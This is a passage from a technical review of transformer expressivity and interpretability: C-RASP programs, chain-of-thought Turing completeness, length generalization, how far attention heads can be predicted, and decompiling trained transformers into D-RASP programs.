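The length generalization guarantee resembles the one for C-RASP, but the idealised learner must also generalize from a limited set of object names to a larger one. Training shifts the numbering of objects by a random amount so that the model has usable vectors for names that short inputs would not need.

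Whether a program exists depends on what the actions can do. Suppose the bag starts with no red balls, and each action either adds red balls or removes all of them. In a *well-formed* domain, every effect listed for an action must change the state, so a plan cannot add red balls when the bag already has some. Additions and removals therefore alternate, and the bag contains red balls exactly when additions outnumber removals.

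Without this rule, counting fails. The sequences "add, add, remove" and "add, remove, add" contain the same actions, but only the second leaves red in the bag. The program would have to find the latest action, as in the flip-flop language.

| Type of domain | Effects of an action | Checking whether a fact holds | C\*-RASP program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete-free | Can only make facts true | Look for the fact at the start or any action that adds it | Always |
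| Well-formed | Always change the state | Compare additions with removals | Always |
| STRIPS, the standard planning formalism | May leave the state unchanged | May require the latest relevant action | Not for some domains |
| Conditional effects | May depend on the current state | May require counting odd and even | Not for some domains |

Sarrof and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of 101 to 200 actions. Accuracy stayed high on the well-formed and delete-free versions of a task in which a robot moves balls, and on the well-formed version of the bag task. In the STRIPS version of the bag task, which allows redundant actions, accuracy fell as plans got longer.

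The third task was Lights Out, a puzzle on a 5-by-5 grid in which pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on or off. Accuracy was no better than chance when each light had one action, even though the set of lights never changed. The models generalized perfectly when each light had a separate action for every combination of its own state and its neighbours' states (eight actions for a corner light). These actions' names record the state of the lights before each press, so the model can check the actions by counting.

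Many practical planning problems are well-formed. In a 2023 competition for planners that learn, 70 percent of the domains came with generators that produce only well-formed problems. Sarrof and colleagues discuss an earlier proof that B-RASP can verify STRIPS plans with a fixed set of objects. However, softmax transformers failed to learn this reliably in the bag task.

### Why intermediate tokens add power

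A transformer has a fixed number of layers, but each token it writes becomes input for the next step. It can therefore use its output as memory and compute for any number of steps. In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues extend C-RASP to work the same way. A program has a rule for each token it can write. It evaluates the rules at the last position, appends the chosen token and repeats.

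For example, plain C-RASP cannot test whether a string has an even number of a's, but two rules are enough with chain of thought:

```
remaining(i) := num_a(i) − 2 · num_m(i)
write m    if remaining(i) > 0
write yes  if remaining(i) = 0
```

Each m cancels two a's. On a string with four a's, the program writes `m m yes` and accepts. With three a's, it writes `m m`. At that point `remaining` is −1 and no rule applies, so the program rejects.

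The same idea can simulate a counter machine, which has a finite set of states and several counters that it can change and compare with zero. Each written token records one step of the machine. The last token gives the current state, and the program computes each counter's value by adding up the changes so far. Counter machines with enough counters can carry out any computation. C-RASP with chain of thought can therefore recognise any language that an ordinary computer program can, as long as membership depends only on how often each letter occurs.

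It cannot do this when the order of the letters matters. Jiang and colleagues show that it cannot recognise palindromes, because checking the second half of the string would require too much information about the first, as copying does.

A special relative positional encoding removes this restriction, but the construction is impractical. The model first writes filler tokens until the binary digits of the current position match the pattern of a letter in the input. For an input of 20 symbols, the text exceeds two million tokens.

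Jiang and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on five arithmetic tasks, including primes and multiplication, with inputs up to length 100. When numbers were written as repeated letters, accuracy was at least 99.7 percent up to length 300 without positional encodings. With binary numbers, accuracy was 100 percent with the special encoding. Without that encoding, accuracy was between 64 and 95 percent at the training lengths and below 1 percent at longer lengths.

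### Reasoning that a model can express but may not extend

Earlier proofs that transformers with chain of thought can perform any computation relied on average-hard attention and did not address whether training would find a solution that works on longer inputs. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues prove that if C-RASP with positional relations can produce the whole chain of thought for a yes-or-no problem, the problem is in TC⁰.

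This is because the tokens a program writes can depend on only limited information about the input. The program can use a fixed number of counts over the input and look directly at only the input's last few symbols. A TC⁰ circuit can compute these counts and identify these symbols, and together they have only polynomially many possible combinations at each input length. The combination determines everything the program will write, so the circuit can look up the final answer in a table.

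This fits the results on counter machines because TC⁰ here allows a separate circuit for every input length, and the table can contain answers that take a very long time to compute. Most theorists believe that tracking permutations of five objects is outside TC⁰, so they should expect that no chain of thought in C-RASP solves it at every length.

Kraus and colleagues identify two operations that make it hard for a model to simulate a general computer: copying text that contains repeats and finding the latest value written to a memory cell. They propose a remedy for each.

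- *Signpost tokens* give every memory cell a unique name from a growing alphabet. The model can then refer to a cell by name instead of copying its surroundings.
- *Value-change records* list the old and new value whenever a cell changes. If a cell starts at 0 and the record contains `0→1`, `1→0` and `0→1`, there are two changes to 1 and one away from it, so the cell holds 1. The model does not need to find the latest change, just as it does not in a well-formed plan.

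With both remedies, C\*-RASP with chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine, the standard model of a general computer. The number of tokens it writes grows in proportion to the machine's running time plus the input length. The guarantee of length generalization again assumes the idealised learner. It also assumes an unlimited supply of signposts, but a model with a context window of N tokens would need only about N/2.

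Kraus and colleagues tested the two formats on 25-million-parameter models trained from scratch, using inputs up to twice the training length. On PARITY, value-change records worked throughout this range, while an ordinary chain of thought failed. Signposts helped the models evaluate logical formulas. When tracking permutations of five objects, models with signposts generalized to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding value-change records improved the results. These figures come from the three best runs for each format.

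The formats also helped pretrained models without further training. The researchers prompted Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters), Mistral Small (24 billion) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion), using ordinary numbers as signposts. This generally improved accuracy on logical formulas and permutations, with larger gains on longer inputs. In another test, the models had to read code that repeatedly assigned values to variables, then give the final values without writing any reasoning. All three did much better when comments in the code recorded each change, as in `node_b: 1 -> 0`. The improvement is consistent with the theory, but accuracy alone does not show whether the models were counting changes. The format may also be hard to apply to everyday reasoning, where it's often unclear what the memory cells would be.

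## What can be predicted about the heads of a given model?

Whether a task has a C-RASP program predicts fairly well whether a small model trained on it will handle longer inputs, but it predicts much less about how the model does so. A program suggests which attention heads to look for, but the theorems only guarantee that some transformer has such heads. A trained model may solve the task with different ones.

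### Finding two a's in a row

Take the task of deciding whether a string over {a, b} contains `aa`. With a relation that singles out the previous position, the program is short:

```
prev_a(i)  := #[j ≤ i, j = i − 1] Q_a(j)
ends_aa(i) := Q_a(i) ∧ prev_a(i) = 1
num_aa(i)  := #[j ≤ i] ends_aa(j)
accept(i)  := num_aa(i) ≥ 1
```

On `abaab`, it finds the pair that ends at position 4:

```
           a  b  a  a  b
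prev_a     0  1  0  1  1
ends_aa    0  0  0  1  0
num_aa     0  0  0  1  1
accept     0  0  0  1  1
```

A transformer that runs this program needs only two layers. In the first, a head attends from each position to the one before it, and the feed-forward network marks every `a` that directly follows another `a`. In the second, a head spreads its attention evenly over the start symbol and all the letters so far. At the end of `abaab` it returns 1/6, because one of the six positions is marked. On `ababb` it returns 0.

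A researcher with this program might therefore expect a first-layer head that attends to the previous token, a second-layer head that attends evenly, and some use of positional information. Only the last expectation is supported by a proof. In 2024, Yang and Chiang wrote that their counting logic "does not seem able to" test for `aa`. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* proved that it cannot, using a 2008 theorem by Krebs that even a stronger logic, with majority quantifiers and only two variables, cannot define the language.

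The quick test from *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* gives a second proof, because two idempotent classes of strings belong to the same group. For non-empty strings without `aa`, only the first and last letters matter. The class of `b` contains the strings that begin and end with `b`, and the class of `ba` contains those that begin with `b` and end with `a`. Both classes are idempotent, since `bb` and `baba` keep the same first and last letters as `b` and `ba` and still lack `aa`. They belong to the same group because appending `a` leads from the class of `b` to the class of `ba`, and appending `b` leads back.

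By the exact correspondence, no fixed-precision softmax transformer without positional encodings can recognise this language at every length, however many layers or heads it has.

Small changes to the task can remove the need for positional information. Huang, Yang and colleagues illustrate positional relations with a program that tests for `ab` over the same two letters, but this task does not require one, as they note themselves. If a b comes anywhere after an a, the string must switch from a to b somewhere between them, and at that point it contains `ab`. A plain program can therefore look for a b with any earlier a:

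```
later_b(i) := Q_b(i) ∧ num_a(i) ≥ 1
accept(i)  := #[j ≤ i] later_b(j) ≥ 1
```

Someone guided by the longer program would look for a previous-token head that the task doesn't need. With a third letter, the shortcut fails because `acb` does not contain `ab`, and the quick test then rules out a plain program. But a plain program can recognise `(ab)*`, whose strings contain neither `aa` nor `bb`, by checking the balance of a's over b's.

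The predictions about individual heads are weaker, since other programs for `aa` lead to other heads. This one counts the a's among the current and previous positions:

```
window(i)  := #[j ≤ i, j ≥ i − 1] Q_a(j)
ends_aa(i) := window(i) = 2
```

The first head divides its attention equally between two positions. The second head could put nearly all its weight on marked positions instead of attending evenly. A program can't be used to predict which head in a layer will do a particular job. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out that a head's place within its layer is arbitrary, so two models trained on the same data may use differently numbered heads for the same job.

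### Associative recall and induction heads

The associative recall program by Yang and colleagues, which looks up the digit after the latest earlier copy of a letter, also starts with the previous token:

```
after_a(i) := ▶j [ j < i, 1 ]          Q_a(j) : 0
out_2(i)   := ▶j [ j < i, same(i,j) ]  Q_2(j) : 0
```

Here `same(i,j)` is true if the same letter comes just before both positions. Similar lines cover the other letters and digits. At each digit, the program outputs the result of the lookup, or a question mark if the letter has not occurred before:

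```
input     b  1  a  3  a  2  b  3  a  1
after_a   0  0  0  1  0  1  0  0  0  1
after_b   0  1  0  0  0  0  0  1  0  0
output    b  ?  a  ?  a  3  b  1  a  2
```

An induction head has nearly the same structure. A first-layer head copies the previous token, and a second-layer head attends to the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current one. C-RASP with positional relations can make the same kind of prediction by counting pairs. With `after_a` now defined by a count one step back, these lines decide whether 2 is the most frequent digit after a:

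```
is_a2(i)  := Q_2(i) ∧ after_a(i) = 1
num_a2(i) := #[j ≤ i] is_a2(j)
next_2(i) := Q_a(i) ∧ num_a2(i) ≥ num_a1(i) ∧ num_a2(i) ≥ num_a3(i)
```

The two programs compute different functions. B-RASP finds the latest digit, which C-RASP cannot do in general. C-RASP finds the most frequent digit. To compare the heads, suppose a model has read `a3b2b1a2c1a` and must predict the next digit:

| Construction | Attention of the second-layer head | Prediction |
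|---|---|---|
| B-RASP lookup | All on the 2 at position 8 | 2 |
| Induction head | Mostly on the 3 at position 2 and the 2 at position 8, equally | 3 or 2, equally likely |
| C-RASP compiled to uniform attention | 1/12 on the start symbol and on each token | 3 and 2 tie |

The last two constructions use the same pair frequencies, but only one has a head that a researcher would recognise as an induction head. B-RASP allows similar substitutions. The proof that it matches LTL uses a case split to replace one letter-comparing head with eight heads whose scores ignore the attending position, and both versions give the same output on every string.

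Positional information is again provably necessary. Suppose a plain C-RASP program over {a, b} could determine at every position whether b had ever immediately followed an earlier copy of the current symbol. At a position that holds b, it could then determine whether the string so far contains `bb`. Plain C-RASP cannot do this, because it is the `aa` problem with the letters swapped.

This fits the experiments of Huang, Yang and colleagues, in which models with APE learned to copy longer strings without repeated symbols, but models with NoPE did not. Accuracy alone does not show whether the successful models had induction heads.

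### Many attention patterns for one bracket language

Any fixed-precision transformer has an equivalent that uses only uniform attention, so attention patterns need not reveal a transformer's task. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that ordinary training also produces very different patterns for the same task. They trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on balanced strings with two types of bracket, nested at most four deep.

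A natural algorithm for predicting closing brackets keeps a stack of the open brackets and reads the top one. Earlier researchers had found trained heads that seemed to do this by attending to the latest unmatched opening bracket. Wen and colleagues' models all predicted closing brackets with at least 97 percent accuracy, but they did not typically attend this way.

To measure the variety, the researchers trained each architecture from 40 random initialisations and added up the squared differences between the models' attention weights on one string. The average difference between two models was 2.20 with positional encodings and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated attention patterns.

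Their proof explains why so many patterns work. Suppose the first layer outputs only each bracket's type and depth. Under mild conditions, the second layer can predict perfectly at every length only if the contributions of each matched pair of brackets cancel out. Otherwise, a long series of matched pairs would outweigh the brackets that are still open. A bracket's contribution is its attention weight times its value vector, so if an opening bracket always gets twice the weight of its partner, the partner's value vector can be twice as long and point the opposite way. Even uniform attention can satisfy this condition, and Wen and colleagues' models with uniform attention reached over 99 percent accuracy.

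Two models with different attention patterns may still be using the same algorithm once their value vectors are considered, because every perfect model of the kind in the proof makes matched brackets cancel. When the researchers fixed the first layer's output in advance, the average difference between models also fell to 0.24.

Cancellation is a testable prediction, but testing it requires looking at the values as well as the attention pattern. Among models with a fixed first layer, those that violated the cancellation condition more did worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length. An additional training objective reduced the violations and improved accuracy on these strings.

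Orderly attention patterns can mislead too. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to output each bracket of its input unchanged. One layer attended mainly to closing brackets, which doesn't help with this task because the model could pass each token forward through its residual connections. They also prove that two transformers can share any single weight matrix and still compute different functions. They criticize methods that inspect one component at a time, and say this criticism does not contradict efforts to reconstruct the whole mechanism of a particular model.

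Later studies found that reconstructing a whole mechanism may not give a unique answer either. In this field, a "circuit" is a part of a model that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task, and is unrelated to circuit classes such as AC⁰. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour without error, that a single circuit could have several valid interpretations, and that several algorithms could perfectly match the network's internal computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits with different structures but identical functions in Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

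One model may use several mechanisms for what looks like a single task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for variants of the same task, such as active and passive sentences. A circuit found on one variant accounted for the model's behaviour on another in fewer than half of the pairs tested.

### Fixed context windows and training

The impossibility result for `aa` applies to a transformer that must handle strings of every length. Within a fixed context window, a plain C-RASP program can number the positions by counting and test each pair of neighbours separately. The test for positions 7 and 8 is:

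```
pos(i)    := #[j ≤ i] 1
at_7(i)   := Q_a(i) ∧ pos(i) = 7
at_8(i)   := Q_a(i) ∧ pos(i) = 8
pair_7(i) := #[j ≤ i] at_7(j) + #[j ≤ i] at_8(j) = 2
```

For strings of up to 100 symbols, 99 such tests are enough. The program has depth 2, so it compiles into a two-layer transformer without positional encodings, in which every head attends uniformly. A model that solves the task on short strings may therefore have no previous-token head. The model is less likely to work this way if it also succeeds on strings much longer than those in training, because it would need tests for positions that did not occur in training.

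Training may also fail to find an algorithm that the architecture can run. Uniform attention can solve the bracket task for strings of any length, but the models that Wen and colleagues trained in the standard way were far from perfect on long ones.

A program is still useful as a hypothesis to test. For `aa`, a researcher could force the second-layer head to attend evenly, or prevent the first layer from using the previous token, and measure the change in accuracy. The result may depend on how the rest of the model responds. Some earlier researchers disabled one head at a time and found little connection between how interpretable a head was and how much it mattered. Others retrained the model while removing heads, and found that most of the remaining heads had recognisable functions. Wen and colleagues suggest the findings differ because only the second group let the other heads adapt.

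### Which inferences hold

In this table, "fixed precision" again means that the transformer rounds its numbers but not the sums inside attention.

| Inference | Status | Reason or assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The model and the program disagree on some string, so the model does not compute the program's function. | Valid | One disagreement is enough |
| A plain C-RASP program solves the task, so some softmax transformer can solve it at every length. | Valid under stated assumptions | Future masking, a start symbol and exact sums inside attention |
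| No plain program can test for `aa`, so no transformer without positional encodings can do so at every length. | Valid under stated assumptions | Softmax attention, future masking and fixed precision |
| No such transformer can test for `aa` in strings of up to 100 symbols. | Invalid | A program can test each pair of positions separately |
| Every plain program for the task nests counts at least k deep, so the model needs at least k layers. | Valid under stated assumptions | Fixed precision, no positional encodings, and correct answers at every length |
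| The program for `aa` attends one step back, so a model that solves the task has a head that does the same. | Invalid | A head that attends to two positions also works |
| Two models recognise the same language, so they use the same algorithm. | Invalid | Different steps can give the same answers |
| A two-layer model predicts brackets perfectly at every length, so matched pairs cancel in its second layer. | Valid under stated assumptions | The first layer outputs only type and depth, and every bracket contributes to the second layer |
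| A head attends evenly, so it does not help with the task. | Invalid | Uniform attention can solve the bracket task |
| A head attends to closing brackets, so the model's output depends on them. | Invalid | Later steps may ignore what the head returns |
| A program for the task exists, so training will find it. | Invalid | A program is good evidence for small models, but no guarantee |

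## Can a trained transformer be translated back into a program?

Many small transformers can be translated back into programs if they work on inputs longer than those in training. Huang and colleagues, who designed D-RASP, translated such models into programs that are often only a few lines long. They tried this only on models trained for a single algorithmic task or formal language, and some of the failed translations probably come from the method rather than the models.

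### Earlier attempts

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first tool to link RASP code with actual weights, but it works in the opposite direction, compiling RASP programs into transformers. Researchers know each compiled model's mechanism in advance, so they can check whether an interpretability method recovers it.

Tracr works out every value each variable in the program can take, given a fixed vocabulary and maximum length. It turns each operation into an attention head or a feed-forward block, arranges these in layers, and gives each variable its own coordinates. For example, a program that computes the proportion of x's so far becomes a transformer with 14 coordinates, of which 12 hold the input, one marks the x's and one holds the result.

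Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, used Tracr to compile about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines into transformer weights, then trained another transformer as a decompiler to predict each program from its weights. On 1,000 new programs, 73 percent of the decompiler's outputs computed the same function as the original program, and 26 percent were identical to it. These results don't carry over to models trained in the ordinary way, because their weights are dense and unstructured, unlike the sparse, orderly weights Tracr produces. The decompiler also had about a thousand times as many parameters as the models it could decompile.

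*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) modifies the transformer so that every trained model converts directly into Python. Each head reads named variables, uses a learned matching rule either to copy a value from one position or to count the positions that match, and writes the result to a new variable. Feed-forward layers act as lookup tables. During training, a head can mix variables and rules, but the mixture gradually narrows to a single choice.

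On inputs of at most 16 tokens, these programs exceeded 99 percent accuracy on five of seven tasks, though ordinary transformers did better on most of the tasks. The programs were also complicated. One sorting program had about 300 lines, not counting the weights of its final classifier, and relied on rules of thumb. For example, one of its heads attends to a 1 for the first output positions and to a 4 for later ones.

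Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) found in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* that the accuracy figures overstated performance because they counted single tokens instead of complete answers. The best addition program got 75 percent of tokens right but only 3 percent of whole sums. Sharpening the choices also lowered accuracy. One addition model solved 90.5 percent of sums while its choices were still soft, but the program extracted from it at that point solved only 14.2 percent.

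Reading the code did help with some errors. A program that counts repeated numbers had a perfect test score but answered 6 when given seven copies of the number 4. Its code counted to seven correctly, but its list of possible answers stopped at 6 because no training example had needed a 7. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained five models, which then answered all 335,922 possible inputs correctly. They had less success with programs that rank symbols by frequency, which were over 2,000 lines long. They could trace particular mistakes in these programs but not recover the whole algorithm.

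### Why the proofs do not give readable programs

The equivalence proofs for C-RASP and LTL show how to translate certain transformers into formulas. But these translations produce a separate formula for each coordinate of the transformer's vectors, or even for each bit, and a single coordinate usually has no meaning by itself. In a transformer without layer normalisation, one can rotate the coordinates and adjust the weight matrices to compensate, which changes all the formulas without changing the output. A wider model also gets more formulas, even if it uses the same algorithm as a narrow one.

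D-RASP avoids this by using variables that refer to tokens and positions. A program starts with `token`, which has one entry for each symbol in the vocabulary, and `pos`, which has one for each position. With the vocabulary {a, b, c}, `token` is (0, 1, 0) wherever the input has a b. There are four operations:

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| `select(q, k, op=A)` | A score for each pair of positions, which the matrix A computes from q at the attending position and k at the attended one |
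| `aggregate(s, v)` | The average of v over all positions so far, weighted by the softmax of the scores in s |
| `element_wise_op(v)` | Any function of the variables at a single position |
| `project(v, op=A)` | A score for each possible next token |

If q and k are both `token`, A is a table with a row for each attending symbol and a column for each attended one. A researcher can read it directly. (A `select` may also depend on the attended position alone.)

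Huang and colleagues extracted this program from a model that finds the most frequent letter in a string:

```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits     = project(a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits)
```

The empty list `s=[]` gives all positions equal weight. For `abbab`, with a start token before it and a separator after it, `a1` is 2/7 for a, 3/7 for b, and 1/7 for each special token. The second line uses each letter's share as its score and ignores the special tokens, so the prediction is b.

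### How D-RASP relates to C-RASP

Huang and colleagues prove that a restricted form of D-RASP gives exactly the same next-token predictions as C-RASP. Programs of this form do not use `pos` and round the results of `aggregate` and `element_wise_op` down to a fixed number of bits. Each matrix entry must be −∞ or the logarithm of a positive fraction.

The logarithms matter because softmax exponentiates the scores. Suppose a head gives each a the score log 2 and each b the score 0. Each a then has twice the weight of a b, so the a's receive 2·#a/(2·#a + #b) of the total attention weight. This is more than one half exactly when 2·#a > #b, which C-RASP can test. The translation in the other direction checks the sign of an equally weighted average, as in the proof for fixed-precision transformers.

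Trained weights satisfy the condition on logarithms only approximately, and some of the extracted programs use `pos`. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a particular extracted program has an equivalent in C-RASP.

### One variable for every path

The vector at each position in a transformer is a sum of contributions from the token, the position and the earlier layers. A linear operation acts on each contribution separately, so a program can track each one as a variable. Layer normalisation prevents this because it divides the sum by its standard deviation, which depends on all the contributions. Huang and colleagues replace this divisor with a trained constant. If the replacement leaves the model's output unchanged, a GPT-2-style transformer translates exactly into D-RASP. They cite a 2025 result by Baroni and colleagues that fine-tuning can adapt language models to this change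 with little loss of performance.

A head in the first layer computes its scores from a query and a key, each of which is the sum of a token part and a position part. Multiplying the two sums gives four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes one `select`. The head also needs two `aggregate` lines, one to average the tokens and one to average the positions. The embedding, query and key matrices combine into one table for each `select`, so the size of the program does not depend on the model's width.

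Later layers do the same with all the variables from earlier layers, which gives one variable for each path that information can take through the network. If each layer has four heads and the translation splits the feed-forward layers by input, the number of variables grows tenfold per layer, from 2 to 20, 200 and 2,000. Each of the four heads in the fourth layer needs a `select` for every pair of the 2,000 variables, which takes 16 million lines. Before pruning, the program for a four-layer model for the most-frequent-letter task has 16,201,616 lines, compared with 56 for a one-layer model. Pruning reduced both to three lines.

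### Pruning and simplifying

Huang and colleagues find the parts that matter by giving each connection in the model a trainable switch. Turning a switch off replaces the connection's signal with a learned constant, so it carries no information about the input. They train the switches to keep the model's predictions close to the original ones while leaving as few connections on as possible.

The procedure prunes in three stages to avoid writing out the millions of lines. It first prunes connections between whole heads and layers, then splits the remaining connections into paths and prunes again, and finally prunes individual `select` terms.

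A program is successful if it makes the same predictions as the model, at every relevant position, on at least 90 percent of inputs. Huang and colleagues call the percentage of matching inputs the match accuracy, and they choose the shortest program that reaches 90 percent.

The procedure then replaces each remaining matrix, where possible, with one from a small library of primitives, such as `k==q` (attend to an equal value), `k==q-1` (attend one step back) or a uniform matrix (attend equally to everything). The library also has element-wise functions, including one that keeps only the largest entry of a vector. If no primitive fits a matrix, the procedure pushes its entries towards zero and whole numbers to make it easier to read. In the published programs, primitives replaced 34 percent of `select` operations, 30 percent of `project` operations and 19 percent of element-wise operations.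 A person still has to interpret the rest from heat maps and examples.

### A program for copying

One task was to copy a list of numbers in which no number repeats. Earlier experiments on this task left open whether transformers solve it with induction heads. The program extracted from a model with two layers and one head per layer does use one. Without its special rules for the start token and the separator, it is:

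```
s1         = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1         = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2         = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
a2         = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
logits1    = project(a2, op=(inp==out))
logits2    = project(op=(favour the end token))
prediction = softmax(logits1 + logits2)
```

The first two lines store the previous token at each position. The next two look for an earlier position whose stored token equals the current token, and retrieve the token there. For the list 14, 23, 6, the program works like this:

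```
token     14    23    6     SEP   14    23    6
a1        BOS   14    23    6     SEP   14    23
a2        -     -     -     14    23    6     SEP
output    -     -     -     14    23    6     EOS
```

BOS is the start token, SEP is the separator and EOS is the end token. After the separator, a special rule retrieves the first number in the list. After the model writes 14, the program finds 23 at the position where `a1` is 14. After the final 6, the lookup finds only the separator. No number gets a high score, so the program's bias toward the end token determines the output.

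All the tables in this program came from the library, and the program matched the model on 94 percent of inputs. A model trained to copy in reverse gave a similar program that retrieves the previous token instead of the next one.

For sorting, the extracted program attends most strongly to the numbers slightly larger than the current one. An element-wise function keeps the largest entry of the result, which is the next number to write.

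The program for brackets nested at most four deep allows another opening bracket if the share of opening brackets exceeds the share of closing brackets by less than four times the start token's share. The start token's share represents the number 1. Yang and Chiang's compiler uses the same construction, but here it came from ordinary training.

### Which models have a readable program?

Huang and colleagues trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested on inputs of up to 150, as in the earlier C-RASP experiments. For each task, they again kept the model that generalized best to longer inputs.

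| Tasks | Generalized to longer inputs? | Number of tasks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages | No | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were addition, PARITY and copying with repeats, none of which has a C-RASP program. Models trained on the same task could also differ. One copying model with four layers and four heads per layer was perfect up to length 50 but scored 0 percent at lengths 101 to 150, and the method could not decompile it.

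The test accounts for some of this difference. A program has to match the model at all lengths up to 150, including those where a failing model may behave erratically. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the pruning for six models that were nearly perfect at the training lengths but failed on longer inputs, and required a match only up to length 50. Three of the six could then be decompiled. For the other three, replacing layer normalisation still reduced the match accuracy almost to zero, so even their correct answers seem to come from a mechanism that this method cannot simplify.

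In five of the failures on formal languages, the model did generalize, so the failure is harder to attribute to the model. For each of these languages, no version with linear layer normalisation reached the 90 percent threshold. Four of the five have known C-RASP programs that need no extension beyond positional relations. One is the language of brackets nested at most three deep, although the method succeeded for depths of 2, 4 and 12. A model can therefore generalize on a task that has a short program and still not be decompilable by this method.

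The fifth language was flip-flop, which has no C-RASP program. The model was perfect on it up to length 150, but Huang and colleagues suggest that their random test strings may have included too few hard cases.

A program can also meet the 90 percent threshold while disagreeing with the model on one input in ten. In two of the published programs, the final simplifications lowered the match accuracy to 80 and 86 percent. Random test inputs can also miss rare errors, as the program that could not answer 7 shows. A decompiled program is therefore good evidence of the algorithm a model usually follows, but it does not guarantee how the model behaves on every input.

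### Language models

Huang and colleagues did not apply their method to language models. They doubt that a short program could describe a whole language model, because its training data requires so much varied knowledge. They think a language model may still contain short programs for particular tasks, and point to the induction heads that researchers have found.

Scale is one obstacle. GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 12 heads per layer, would need more than 10³² lines before pruning, by the same formula that gives 16,201,616 lines for a model with four layers and four heads per layer. The staged procedure avoids writing out all these lines, but it depends on removing most of the connections early. The method also does not cover the rotary position encodings that most newer models use.

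### Do two models run the same program?

Models trained on the same task can yield different programs. Huang and colleagues trained ten models with different random seeds on each of the eight algorithmic tasks. For finding the most frequent letter, all ten gave the same program, although pruning had left seven different arrangements of heads and layers. The program does not specify which head performs each step, so it can show that two differently arranged models use the same algorithm. For copying without repeats, seven of the ten models could be decompiled, and they gave three different programs.

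The link between decompilation and length generalization was also less exact across seeds. On a task with three interleaved majority problems, two of the ten models could be decompiled, although none generalized. On a task of copying strings in which only pairs of neighbouring symbols were unique, all ten generalized but only seven could be decompiled.

Further training can change the program without improving the model. Partway through training, a model for this last task matched the current and previous tokens in two separate `select` operations and added their scores. By the end, it combined three neighbouring tokens into a single variable and then matched on that variable. Both versions were almost perfect at every length tested, so an extracted program describes one model at one point in its training rather than the task itself.

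*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm without first identifying the algorithm. The method creates variants of each model by changing components that do not affect its behaviour on the task, then measures how well a linear transformation can convert one model's internal vectors into another's.

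If two models use different algorithms, each should resemble its own variants more than it resembles the other model, so the score is near 0. If they use the same algorithm, the other model should be closer than a variant about half the time, so the score is near 1.

To check the test on models with known algorithms, Sun and Toneva wrote six RASP programs that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two use counting to look for duplicates. They turned each program into a transformer and made 100 variants of it. Scores were high between variants of the same program, averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The score therefore depends on how similar two algorithms are, not only on whether they are the same.

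They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia language models on the task of naming the person who receives an object. Earlier researchers had found one circuit for this task in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but 0.13 between them. The largest Pythia model in the comparison, with 2.8 billion parameters, appeared to use the same algorithm as one with 160 million, so researchers might be able to study the smaller model instead.

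The test still requires knowing which components can safely be changed, and Sun and Toneva took that information for these models from the earlier circuit studies. Two pairs of models from different families also scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.
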